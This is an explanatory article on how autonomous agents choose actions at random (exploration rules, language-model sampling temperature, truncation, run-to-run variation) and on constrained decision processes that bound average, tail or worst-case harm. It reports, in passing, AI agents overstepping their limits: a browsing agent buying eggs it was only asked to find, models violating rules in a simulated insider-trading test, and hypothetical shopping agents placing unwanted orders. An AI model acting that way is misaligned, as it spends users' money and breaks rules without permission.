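# Randomized action selection in autonomous agents and how to bound its worst outcomes

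## How agents come to choose actions at random

In randomized action selection, an autonomous agent picks its next action by a weighted random draw, so it may act differently in the same situation. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its actions, has relied on such draws for decades. Agents built on large language models also act partly at random, because the model normally samples the text it produces, and that text includes commands to open pages, send messages and make payments.

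A user asks an agent, here a program that carries out tasks by acting on websites, to compare grocery prices at two online shops. Once the agent has found the prices, it can ask the user what to do next, fill a cart with the cheaper items, or buy them. Each of these is an action, and the agent's policy is the rule that gives its probability of taking each action in each situation. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, from first action to last.

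The user can answer a question in seconds and empty an unwanted cart almost as quickly, but an order spends money, and the shop may refuse to cancel it. In 2025, OpenAI's browsing agent Operator bought eggs for a journalist who had asked it only to find cheap ones. The shops are also an open environment, meaning one whose situations and consequences the designer cannot list in advance. For example, a shop that has saved the user's card details might complete the order at the first click on "continue", so an action the designer thought harmless may turn out to be a purchase.

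### Exploration during learning

An agent trained by reinforcement learning estimates how good each action is in each situation. A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. This works badly early on, when most estimates are rough, because the agent may never retry an action that gave a poor result once. On a standard set of 2,000 simulated problems with ten options each, a purely greedy learner found the best option in only about a third of them. Designers therefore make the agent explore, which means taking actions that do not currently look best to learn what they lead to.

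The simplest recipe is epsilon-greedy exploration. With probability ε, a small number that the designer sets, the agent picks uniformly among all k available actions. Otherwise it takes the best-looking one. This gives

P(best-looking action) = 1 − ε + ε/k, and P(any other action) = ε/k.

With ε at 0.1 and three actions, the grocery agent asks 93.3% of the time, fills the cart 3.3% of the time and buys 3.3% of the time. *Exploration and Exploitation*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, criticizes this rule for treating all actions other than the best one alike, which wastes effort. In a shopping agent this is also hazardous, because the chance of an order stays at 3.3% however bad the order looks.

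Softmax selection, also called Boltzmann selection, ties the probability of an action to its score:

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(b)/T)

Here Q(a) is the score of action a, the sum runs over all actions b, and T is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. Suppose the scores are 5 for asking, 3 for filling the cart and 0 for buying. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 1, which sum to 169.5, so the agent buys with probability 1/169.5, or about 0.6%. The same calculation at two other temperatures gives the rest of the table.

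| Temperature | Ask | Fill cart | Buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.0045% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 11.8% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 69.0% | 25.4% | 5.7% |

At a given temperature, the relative odds of two actions depend only on the gap between their scores. An action that scores two points below another, as filling the cart does relative to asking, comes up exp(−2/T) times as often, or about 14% as often at temperature 1. Temperature changes the odds most when the gap is large. Between the first row and the last, the chance of asking falls by less than a third, while the chance of buying grows almost 1,300-fold. A designer who watches only what the agent usually does could miss most of this change.

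In Thompson sampling, which the same textbook describes, the randomness comes from the agent's estimates of value. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the true value of each action, draws one value from each distribution and takes the action with the highest draw. As evidence comes in, the distributions narrow and the agent's choices vary less. An agent can also explore without randomness by adding a bonus to each action's estimated value, larger for actions it has seldom tried, and taking the action with the highest total. Removing randomness does not by itself remove the risk, since such an agent could place an order precisely because it had never placed one before.

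Many training methods adjust the policy directly and add an entropy bonus to the reward, which keeps the policy from fixing on one action too early. Entropy, H = −Σ P(a) ln P(a), measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. It is zero when one action has all the probability and largest when every action is equally likely. Training maximizes the expected score plus β times H, where the designer chooses the weight β. For a single decision with fixed scores, the best policy under this objective is exactly the softmax distribution with temperature β. In the grocery example with β = 1, always asking gives a total of 5. The softmax mixture has an expected score of 4.73 and an entropy of 0.40, for a total of 5.13, so this training favors an agent that keeps a 0.6% chance of buying. The ideal policy never reduces that chance to exactly zero, because raising it slightly above zero always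 adds more through entropy than it loses in score.

### Sampling in language models

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. At each position, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token, sometimes after dropping the least likely ones (truncation). The software adds that token to the text, and the network computes the next scores from the extended text. The model generates a purchase command the same way, as a tool name followed by a product and a quantity, and multiplying the probabilities of the command's tokens gives the probability of the whole command. If the first token has a 2% chance and each of the four after it has a 95% chance, the command comes out about 1.6% of the time, with nearly all of the uncertainty in the first draw.

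Most current agents write out reasoning before they act, and the software samples that too. A stray phrase such as "the user needs these by Friday" can make the purchase command much more likely. The agent's policy over actions is therefore an average over all the reasoning it might have written. No table of that policy exists, so an investigator has to estimate it by resampling, which means rerunning the model many times from the same point to see how its actions vary.

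*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much agents' actions vary when they repeat the same task. Six models from 2024 and 2025 each attempted 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1, with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for which tools the agent called and in what order. Agreement on the arguments, such as search terms and dates, averaged 0.69 and dropped to 0.52 on deliberately vague requests. Sixty percent of the divergences began within the first two steps. Agents completed 90.2% of runs correctly where tool sequences were consistent, against 61.2% where they were not. Varied arguments had no significant link with failure, and Yagubyan calls that variation benign. This is fair for the wording of a search, but variation is riskier in an order form, where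 the arguments include the quantity and delivery address.

Temperature affects some models more than others. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reran a simulated insider-trading scenario at a range of temperatures. As temperature increased, violation rates rose about tenfold in DeepSeek and Qwen models but stayed near zero in Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B. Mistral Small 3.2 broke the rules in 59% to 76% of runs at every temperature, slightly less often at the higher ones. These results would follow from the softmax formula if the forbidden action scored somewhat below the alternatives in the DeepSeek and Qwen models, very far below them in the three models with near-zero rates, and above them in the Mistral model.

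A company that deploys an agent may be unable to change its model's sampling temperature, because some providers fix it. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns an error when a request sets a temperature other than the default. AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* requires requests to that model to set the temperature to 1.0 or leave it unset. A user's post in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models* reproduces a similar error for GPT-5 mini.

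### Variation nobody chose

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deliberate sampling from variation caused by the hardware and software that run a model. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and a server may change that order from one request to the next. This usually has no visible effect. But if a model completing a recipe gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a rounding difference can reverse their ranking and change the text from that point on, even at temperature zero. In an analysis that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab attributes most of this variation to server load, because providers process many customers' requests together and the size of the batch varies with traffic. Providers may also update a model without changing its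 name.

On the live web, an agent's environment also varies. A shop may change a price, run out of flour or test a new checkout page on half of its visitors. Yagubyan deliberately excluded this variation by using simulated tools, so the figures above probably understate how much a browsing agent's behavior differs between runs.

To limit randomness, a designer can set ε to zero after training and can calculate a temperature's effect on a known set of scores. The designer has no comparable control over other customers' traffic or a shop's redesign, and no formula gives their probabilities.

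### Why designers randomize

The oldest reason for an agent to choose actions at random is to learn, and it applies mainly to training. A deployed language model does not ordinarily update itself during a shopping trip, so it learns nothing from an unusual choice unless the provider later trains on the record. The case for sampling in deployment rests more on variety. Joshi and colleagues, who argue strongly against deterministic output, cite earlier findings that always choosing the most likely token tends to produce repetitive text. They also describe a method that relies on variation, in which a model samples several lines of reasoning and takes a vote among the answers, which raises accuracy on mathematics problems.

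An agent that tries a hard problem several times can succeed where a single try would fail. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software repair tasks. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks in a single try. With five tries, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once, though only 15.5% all five times. With a simpler set of tools, it solved 31.4% at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, so sampling found solutions that it missed when it always chose the most likely token. But Devstral-2, a stronger model, did about equally well at temperature 0 and at its recommended temperature of 0.2.

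Retrying is useful in coding because automated tests can identify the attempt that worked and the developer can discard the rest. But if an agent orders groceries during a failed attempt, the groceries still arrive. More tries make accidents more likely, just as they make success more likely. An agent with a 0.6% chance of buying something at each decision has about a 45% chance of buying something at least once in a hundred decisions.

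Randomness also protects against an opponent who can predict a fixed rule. An inspector who always checks the north gate catches no smugglers once they know the habit, while one who tosses a coin each day to choose between two gates catches half of them whichever gate they use. Randomness could similarly protect an agent that compares prices, if a shop learned to recognize the agent's routine and prepared a special price for its visits.

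Constraints are another reason for an agent to choose actions at random. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Eitan Altman that the best policy under several limits on average cost may have to mix actions at random. For example, if a budget allows an average of 10 euros per episode and the useful purchase costs 20, an agent can buy in half of its episodes and spend nothing in the rest. Its average spending then meets the budget exactly, although half of the episodes exceed 10 euros.

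Whether that is acceptable depends on what the budget was for. A household that shops every week may not mind, but someone with 12 euros in the bank would. A designer can set a limit for the average episode, for the worst few or for every one. None of the reasons for randomizing requires the agent to choose from every possible action. The grocery agent could vary its search terms, try the shops in a different order and attempt the comparison several times without being allowed to buy anything, but it would then be useless to a user who wants the groceries ordered. For each thing an agent might do, its designer therefore has to decide whether random selection must never lead to that outcome or may do so rarely.

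## What lowering the temperature changes and what it does not

To make an agent's unwanted purchases rare or eliminate them, a designer might start by lowering its model's sampling temperature. If the agent is sensible most of the time, its harmful actions should be among its improbable ones, and a lower temperature makes improbable tokens rarer. Truncation removes the least likely tokens altogether. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the agent should repeat its usual behavior on every run. Cohere tells developers in its help page *Temperature* that a temperature of 0 "will always yield the same output".

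The argument holds only if the harmful action is improbable, sampling causes most of the variation in what an agent does, and cutting unlikely tokens also cuts unlikely actions. Each of these conditions is true in only some settings.

### When the harmful action is improbable

The argument works well for the grocery agent described above, which scores asking the user at 5, filling the cart at 3 and buying at 0. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the agent's chance of placing an order within a hundred decisions from about 45% to less than 0.5%. But a company that ran ten thousand of these hundred-decision episodes at the lower temperature should still expect an unwanted order in about 45 of them, because any temperature above zero leaves every action possible.

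Truncation can reduce an option's chance of being selected to exactly zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely options. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely options whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1.

Suppose for now that each of the grocery agent's actions is a single token. With k set to 2, the agent never buys, whatever the temperature. With p set to 0.95, the result depends on the temperature. At temperature 1, asking and filling the cart together have 99.4% of the probability, so the software removes buying as an option. At temperature 2, they have just over 94%, so the software has to include buying to reach 95%, and the agent buys 5.7% of the time, as it would without truncation. The switch happens near temperature 1.9, where the chance of an order jumps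 from zero to about 5% per decision.

Top-k has a different weakness. It keeps k options, however bad they are. If the shop's cart stops working and the agent can only ask or buy, setting k to 2 removes neither option.

### When the harmful action ranks first

Suppose a confusing web page reverses the scores, so that buying gets 5, filling the cart 3 and asking 0. The agent buys 69.0% of the time at temperature 2, 87.6% at temperature 1, 98.2% at temperature 0.5 and 100% at temperature 0. Truncation makes this worse too, because at temperature 0.5 a top-p of 0.95 removes every option except buying.

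A harmful action does not have to rank first to become more likely as the temperature falls. For fixed scores, the softmax formula gives

d ln P(a) / d(1/T) = Q(a) − average score,

where the average weights each action's score by its current probability. A small drop in temperature therefore raises the chance of every action that scores above the current average. Imagine a page on which asking scores 5, buying scores 4 and twenty irrelevant links score 0 each. The agent buys 18.7% of the time at temperature 2, 24.5% at temperature 1 and 11.9% at temperature 0.5. Cooling first takes probability away from the useless links, and buying gets part of it. A designer who compared only the two higher temperatures would conclude that cooling makes this agent more dangerous, and one who compared only the two lower ones would conclude the opposite.

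Real agents do make such consistent errors. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required them to search for and combine information from several documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate and most consistent of the four, yet 61% of its errors came on questions where it followed at most two different sequences of actions in ten runs, against 25% for Llama 3.1 70B. Some of these errors were correct answers that the automatic scoring rejected because of their form, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the official answer used an ampersand. This was true of about 30% of the consistent errors on the hardest questions.

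Averaging over several runs does little to correct errors they share. A majority vote among three runs improved accuracy by at most two percentage points. When an agent answered only if all three runs agreed, accuracy rose by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but roughly 40% to 45% of the questions went unanswered. A shopping agent could use this method to decide when to stop and ask, as long as the three runs only propose an order and don't place it.

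### Why a bound on tokens is no bound on actions

The examples so far treated each action as one token. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) points out that tokens and actions rarely correspond one to one. For example, "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token. A limit on the tokens a model may draw can therefore leave its actions almost unrestricted.

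A rare action can consist entirely of common tokens. Top-p sampling at 0.95 never removes a token with a probability above 5%, because the remaining tokens cannot add up to 95% without it. If a purchase command consists of five tokens with a 30% chance each, top-p sampling keeps all five at any p above 0.7, although the whole command comes up only 0.24% of the time.

Lowering the temperature to zero can make an agent always choose a less likely action, because the most likely first token can belong to that action. Suppose a grocery agent starts a question to the user with "Should" 30% of the time and with "Would" another 30%, and starts a purchase command with "buy" the remaining 40%. At temperature 1, it asks a question 60% of the time. At temperature 0, the software picks the most likely token, "buy", so the agent places an order every time.

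Truncating an agent's choice of action can prevent very little when the model writes out its reasoning first. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of writing the mistaken sentence "the user needs these by Friday". The purchase command has a 96% chance after that sentence and a 1% chance without it, so the agent buys 10.5% of the time overall. Applying a top-p of 0.95 to the command removes buying in the ordinary case, but after the mistaken sentence it removes every alternative to buying. The agent now buys 10% of the time. The truncation works as designed on the command but prevents almost no purchases, because the decision was effectively made in the reasoning, where each word was plausible enough to survive truncation.

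### Variation at temperature zero

The coding experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues also tested whether temperature zero makes agents' results repeatable. It covered three models, each with two sets of tools and at two temperatures, and produced 60,000 attempts. With identical settings, the share of tasks an agent solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Temperature zero did not reduce the standard deviation of the scores for any combination of model and tools. With one set of tools, Qwen3-32B's score at temperature zero ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

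Retries show more directly that runs still vary at temperature zero. At that setting, Devstral-2 with the richer set of tools solved 35.4% of the tasks in a single try and about 60% at least once in five tries, the largest benefit from retrying in the experiment. If the runs had been identical, retrying would not have solved any more tasks.

Temperature zero delayed the point at which runs separated. For DeepSWE-preview with the simpler tools, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56, which is still very early in a long attempt. In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B had to change part of Django, a framework for building websites. Their output matched for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The "search" run looked only in the file where it expected the code, put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the "check" run searched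 the whole directory and succeeded.

Lower temperatures had a clearer effect on the shorter tasks in Mehta's experiment, which averaged about four or five steps. For 20 of the questions, Mehta compared three temperatures with five runs at each. The table gives the average number of different action sequences.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Accuracy across the three |
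|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 85–87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 75–76% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 85–87% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 82–83% |

Lowering the temperature to zero made the four agents more consistent but barely changed their accuracy. The Claude and Gemini agents took the same actions every time, while the Llama agent still followed more than two sequences of actions per question. In a separate test, however, an older model, GPT-4o, gained nine points in accuracy at temperature zero. Twenty questions are too few to detect small effects.

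The length of the task probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of agents that test computer systems for weaknesses, bounds the probability that two runs match throughout. If a run contains L sampled decisions, and each has at most a probability κ of coming out the same way twice, that probability is at most κ^L. With κ at 0.99, the bound is 95% for five decisions and 0.7% for five hundred. Lowering the temperature raises κ, but a long task can cancel the gain. The study therefore treats temperature as a secondary tool. It recommends first sorting files by fixed rules, so that later stages always start from the same input, then capping the number of turns and requiring every internal answer to follow a set format.

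Some systems vary very little between runs at temperature zero. *MemCode* (2026), which presents a memory system for agents, includes six such runs on 1,540 questions about long conversations. The best run had only 13 more correct answers than the worst, a difference of 0.84 percentage points. However, individual results can change even when the total barely does. Two of the runs got 1,200 and 1,199 questions right, but their scores by question type imply that at least five individual results changed. So few changes hardly affect a benchmark score, but they would matter more to the affected customers if each one decided whether an agent placed an order.

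Engineers can remove the variation caused by rounding and server load. SGLang, a program for running language models, has a mode that keeps arithmetic results the same however many requests the server processes together. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), this mode slows the system by 34% on average, compared with 61.5% for an earlier version by Thinking Machines Lab. The mode also accepts a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, so an engineer can repeat a run exactly even at temperature 1.

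Repeatability and low temperature are separate choices. An investigator who has the random seed and a record of the web pages can replay an unwanted purchase to look for its cause, but fixing the seed does not make such a purchase less likely. On the live web, even a changed price gives the model a new input, and a repeatable system can respond to it with a purchase it has never made before.

### When the arguments vary

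Yagubyan concludes from 1,140 recorded runs that varied arguments are benign. Those runs cannot show whether this holds for a price, a quantity or a delivery address, because the ten simulated tools included a product search but nothing that could place an order. The most consequential actions available to an agent were sending an email and creating a calendar event.

The measure of agreement also gives every argument the same weight. It divides the number of matching field-and-value pairs by the number of distinct pairs in the two calls. An order form might have five fields: product, quantity, address, delivery date and a note to the courier. If two runs differ only in the wording of the note, four of the six distinct pairs match, for a score of 0.67. The score is the same if the runs differ only in the quantity, with one carton of eggs in the first and ten in the second. Much of the variation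 in the experiment was harmless, such as "Alice" against "alice" in a search that ignored capital letters. An average dominated by such differences cannot show how often the fields that affect spending are wrong.

The scoring caught some serious errors. In one task, an email to Alice counted as correct only if it went to her address and mentioned the new meeting time of 3 p.m. This is somewhat reassuring for requests that state the value the agent has to enter, but not for vague requests, where the arguments varied most. For "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", the scoring accepted any use of the calendar tool. A request for "some eggs" is similarly vague, so the agent has to make up the quantity.

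The clarity of the request affected agreement on arguments more than the choice of model did, so asking the user how many eggs to buy may help more than switching models. Yagubyan ran everything at temperature 1 and so did not test whether a lower temperature would make the arguments more consistent. If the request doesn't specify a quantity, temperature zero would at best make the agent choose the same arbitrary quantity each time.

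### Models told to choose at random

Some designs need random behavior. For example, a company might want a person to check one order in ten, chosen unpredictably. Gu and colleagues found that models are bad at making this kind of random choice when the instructions leave it to them.

Three Gemini models were told to protect four servers, A to D, by inspecting one at random on each request, with equal probability. If a model follows the instruction, an attacker who picks one server gets through 75% of the time, and no inspection policy can do better against an attacker who knows the odds. Over 1,024 separate requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C about 70% of the time and server D about 0.1% of the time. An attacker who always chose D would have succeeded in 99.9% of attempts. Across the three models, the best attack succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time.

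Varying temperature, top-p and top-k did not make the choices pass standard statistical tests of randomness. Temperatures from 2.5 to 10 also failed, and produced many answers in the wrong format. With written reasoning switched off, a Qwen3 model answered 42 every time it was asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities the model has computed, which may not resemble those in the instruction. The same models spread their choices more evenly before their final stages of training, so the later training may be making the bias worse.

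Models did much better when the prompt included a random number. Given a number between 0 and 1 and asked to base their choice on it, Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or more passed the tests for both random digits and a bell-shaped distribution. Letting a model write and run its own code was less reliable. The code usually set no seed, and the isolated environment that ran it appeared to start from the same seed each time, so the results repeated. Telling the model to take the seed from the clock fixed this for Gemini 3 Pro but only sometimes for Gemini 2.5.

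Ordinary software, rather than the model, can choose which orders to spot-check. It can generate a random number between 0 and 1 for each order and send the order to a person whenever the number is below 0.1. The designer then knows the probability exactly, and no web page or wording of the request can change it.

### The case for keeping variability

Lowering the temperature can make an agent worse at its job. Bjarnason and colleagues found that at temperature zero, DeepSWE-preview's score on the coding tasks fell by 11 percentage points with the simpler tools and by 15 with the richer set. These drops are around ten times the standard deviation between runs, so chance does not explain them. The effect depends on the model, since Devstral-2's score did not measurably fall. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* warns that a temperature below 1.0 may cause looping or poorer performance, particularly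 in complex reasoning. Looping can also cause harm, since an agent stuck on a checkout page might submit the same order several times.

Joshi and colleagues also defend variability on safety grounds. A single deterministic run shows only the response the model ranks first, so a dangerous response ranked a close second stays hidden until a small change in the prompt moves it to the top. In their experiments, tests with one deterministic answer per prompt underestimated such risks, and repeated sampling with varied prompts exposed them. They add that once an attacker finds a prompt that defeats a deterministic system, that prompt works every time.

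The first of these points is a strong argument for sampling widely during testing but a weaker one for a high temperature in deployment, because a designer can study the model at several temperatures and deploy it at a low one, as long as the tests include the deployed setting. The protection against attackers is also limited, because a trick that works one time in five has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once if the attacker can try it five times.

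Joshi and colleagues separate three things a designer might want to keep stable: the exact output, the distribution of outputs, and their meaning. Someone who uses a shopping agent mostly needs the meaning to stay stable. The agent can phrase its question in many ways without harm, as long as it asks. Temperature affects both the wording and the decision, so a designer cannot use it to keep one steady while the other varies.

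Some providers that fix the temperature ignore a developer's attempt to change it instead of returning an error. Google ignores temperature, top-p and top-k in Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and plans to return an error only in later models. A program that sets the temperature to zero on these two models will run normally, with no sign that the setting has no effect. Mehta had the opposite problem with Gemini 3 Pro, which produced identical action sequences in more than 99% of runs at temperature 0.7 until top-p was also changed.

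Google advises developers who want more consistent output to write explicit rules into the model's instructions. A rule such as "never place an order without asking" could lower the purchase command's score far more than the scores of other commands, which no temperature setting can do. But the model still assigns the purchase command a probability, and the rule does not cap it.

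## Limits on the average, on the worst cases and on every case

To cap an agent's unwanted purchases, a designer first has to say how much harm is acceptable. Research on safe reinforcement learning usually does this with a cost, which measures harm or rule-breaking, and a budget, which is the largest cost the designer accepts. An episode's cost, C, is the sum of the costs of its actions. For the grocery agent, each euro spent without permission could count as one unit of cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) studies simulated running robots that incur a cost of 1 for every step above a speed threshold. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and the budget of 25 covers 25 such steps.

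Designers measure harm separately from reward so that success cannot offset it. If the two were combined into a single score, an agent that saved the user 30 euros on groceries could still score positively after placing a 20-euro order nobody wanted.

The standard mathematical setting is the constrained Markov decision process, and the usual reference is Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The model consists of states (the situations an agent can be in), actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward and a cost for each action in each state, the probabilities of the starting states, and a budget that limits the cost. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The best policy is the one with the highest expected reward among those that stay within the budget. A designer can also track several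 costs, such as money spent and messages sent, and give each its own budget.

### Four limits on one gamble

An agent that acts at random, or in a changing environment, has a different cost in each episode. With d for the budget, a designer can require four different things:

- An expected-cost limit, E[C] ≤ d, keeps the cost averaged over episodes within the budget.
- A chance limit, P(C > d) ≤ δ, keeps the probability of exceeding the budget at or below a stated value δ.
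- A CVaR limit, CVaR_α(C) ≤ d, keeps the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes within the budget.
- A sure limit, P(C ≤ d) = 1, keeps every episode within the budget.

CVaR stands for conditional value at risk. Its formula is

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1,

where F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes does not exceed. Tetteh and Fleming estimate it for the worst tenth by running 100 episodes, sorting them by cost and averaging the ten most expensive.

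Suppose that an episode consists of a single choice. A safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, a risky one has reward 10 and cost 100, and the budget is 25. An agent that takes the risky action with probability p has an average cost of 100p, so an expected-cost limit allows p up to 25%. Every risky episode exceeds the budget, so a 1% chance limit allows p up to 1%. A CVaR limit on the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes allows p up to 2.5%, since a quarter of those episodes then have cost 100 and the rest have cost 0, for an average of 25. The sure limit rules out the risky action.

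| Limit | Risky action allowed in | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 25% of episodes | 2.5 | 25 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 2.5% | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Chance, 1% | 1% | 0.1 | 1 |
| Sure | none | 0 | 0 |

Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a guarantee for every episode usually lowers reward, as it does here. A limit on the average can miss the worst episodes. In an example from Tetteh and Fleming, a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is only 10, well within the budget of 25, but its worst ten episodes average 100.

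The order of the limits in the table is not fixed. It changes with the cost of the risky action:

| Cost of the risky action | Expected cost | CVaR, worst tenth | Chance, 1% | Sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 26 | 96% | 9.6% | 1% | never |
| 100 | 25% | 2.5% | 1% | never |
| 10,000 | 0.25% | 0.025% | 1% | never |

A chance limit does not depend on how far an episode exceeds the budget. It allows the risky action in 1% of episodes whether the action costs 26 or 10,000, and at 10,000 the average cost is 100, four times the budget. The expected-cost and CVaR limits tighten as the harm grows. The sure limit switches from always allowing the action to never allowing it once the cost passes 25. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) proves more generally that, under a sure limit, a tiny change in a cost or a budget can sharply reduce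 the best achievable reward. A sure limit would therefore be awkward for a designer who is unsure whether an action costs 24 or 26.

Chance limits have another weakness in longer episodes. Suppose the agent faces the same choice ten times per episode and remembers what it has done. The first risky action exceeds the budget, and nine more do not make a violation more likely. The best policy under the 1% chance limit therefore takes the risky action all ten times in 1% of episodes and never in the others. Its average reward is 1, ten times what it would earn by stopping after the first risky action, and each bad episode has a cost of 1,000. Under an expected-cost or CVaR limit, this agent would gain nothing by bunching its risky actions into the same episodes, because each one adds to the total cost.

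A designer can make an expected-cost limit as strict as a chance limit by redefining the cost. If an episode scores 1 when it exceeds the budget and 0 otherwise, its average score is the probability of exceeding the budget, and limiting that average to 0.01 gives the 1% chance limit. Wachi and colleagues describe a similar conversion for individual steps. The chance of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps, so a limit on that number also limits the chance. The conversion is conservative because an episode with two unsafe steps counts twice.

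### Discounts and refunds

Two details of the definitions matter for an agent that spends money. The first is discounting, which gives later costs less weight. The chance limit in Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, has the form

P(Σ γᵗ c_t ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ,

where c_t is the cost of step t and γ is a number below 1. With γ at 0.99, an unwanted order after 100 steps counts for only 37% of its price, though the shop charges the card in full. Discounting makes the mathematics of long or endless tasks manageable. Tetteh and Fleming measure full, undiscounted costs when they test trained policies, even though the training methods discount them.

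The second detail is whether the budget has to hold at the end of an episode or throughout it. McMahan and Zhu study the stricter version, which they call an anytime constraint. In their example of a car on a long trip, burning fuel is a cost, the tank's capacity is the budget, and refueling is a negative cost. A car that runs out of fuel halfway can't reach a filling station further along the road. Similarly, a shopping agent that spends 100 euros and later gets a 90-euro refund ends the episode within a budget of 25, but the user may have missed a rent payment in between. If costs are never negative, the two versions are the same.

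### Why the best policy may have to gamble

In the single-choice example, the best policy under the expected-cost limit takes the risky action in 25% of episodes. This is better than making the same choice every time, because always choosing the safe action earns nothing and always choosing the risky one has an average cost of 100, which exceeds the limit. The example is the simplest case of Altman's result on randomizing, with only one limit. Randomizing is unnecessary when the policy with the highest reward is within the limit, as it is when the risky action has a cost of 20.

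The agent still needs to randomize even if the designer subtracts a penalty for harm from its reward. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 points for each unit of harm. The risky action then scores 10 − 0.1 × 100 = 0, the same as the safe one, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. With a smaller penalty it always takes the risky action, and with a larger one it never does. No penalty by itself makes taking the risky action 25% of the time the best choice. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes the same argument in general terms against the idea that a single reward can express any goal.

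The best policy needs little randomness. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with K limits on long-run average costs, some optimal policy randomizes in at most K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that K limits on discounted costs require at most K more actions than a policy without randomness would use. With one limit, the agent can therefore follow a fixed rule in every state but one, where it chooses randomly between two actions. But it may return to that state many times, and the second paper shows that such a policy may need infinitely many random draws.

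The agent can also draw a whole policy at random before the episode begins. *Optimal policies for constrained average-cost Markov decision processes* (González-Hernández and Villarreal, 2009) shows that under m limits, some optimal policy is a mixture of at most m + 1 deterministic policies. In the example these are "always safe" and "always risky", mixed three to one. Average reward and average cost both change linearly with the risky policy's share, so the designer can raise that share until the average cost reaches the budget.

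This mixing lets safe episodes offset harmful ones. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example with two states, left and right. An agent that starts on the right gets one point of reward and one point on a separate safety score. An agent that starts on the left can stay there for no points, or move right for one point of reward and minus one on safety. The average safety score must not fall below zero, and only the first step counts. If every episode starts on the left, the agent must always stay there. If 80% start there, the best policy moves 25% of the time and earns 0.4 on average, twice as much as the best policy without randomness. If 60% start there, it moves two thirds of the time. Moving is equally harmful in all three cases, but the best policy moves more often when more episodes start on the right.

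The best policy can therefore look wrong from the agent's current state. According to *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), limits on expected frequencies can produce a unique optimal policy that violates Bellman's principle of optimality. The principle holds that the rest of an optimal plan should be optimal from the current state onward, whatever has happened so far. Limits on each individual run do not cause this problem. *SteinGate* (2026) objects to expected-cost limits on similar grounds, because a policy can meet them by offsetting rare catastrophes with many safe runs.

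*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) uses a self-driving car that changes lanes at random to illustrate the undesirable behavior that can result from randomized action selection. The blog post also objects that a company that chooses at random what each customer gets will have trouble explaining the result or taking responsibility for it. Even if the company could replay the draw, a customer who got a bad result would still have no good explanation for it.

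When the only limit is on a long-run average, a fixed rotation can do as well as randomizing. An agent that takes the risky action in every fourth episode causes the same average harm as one that takes it with probability 25%. The rotation is easier to audit, but it still exceeds the limit in a quarter of its episodes, because the limit applies only to the average.

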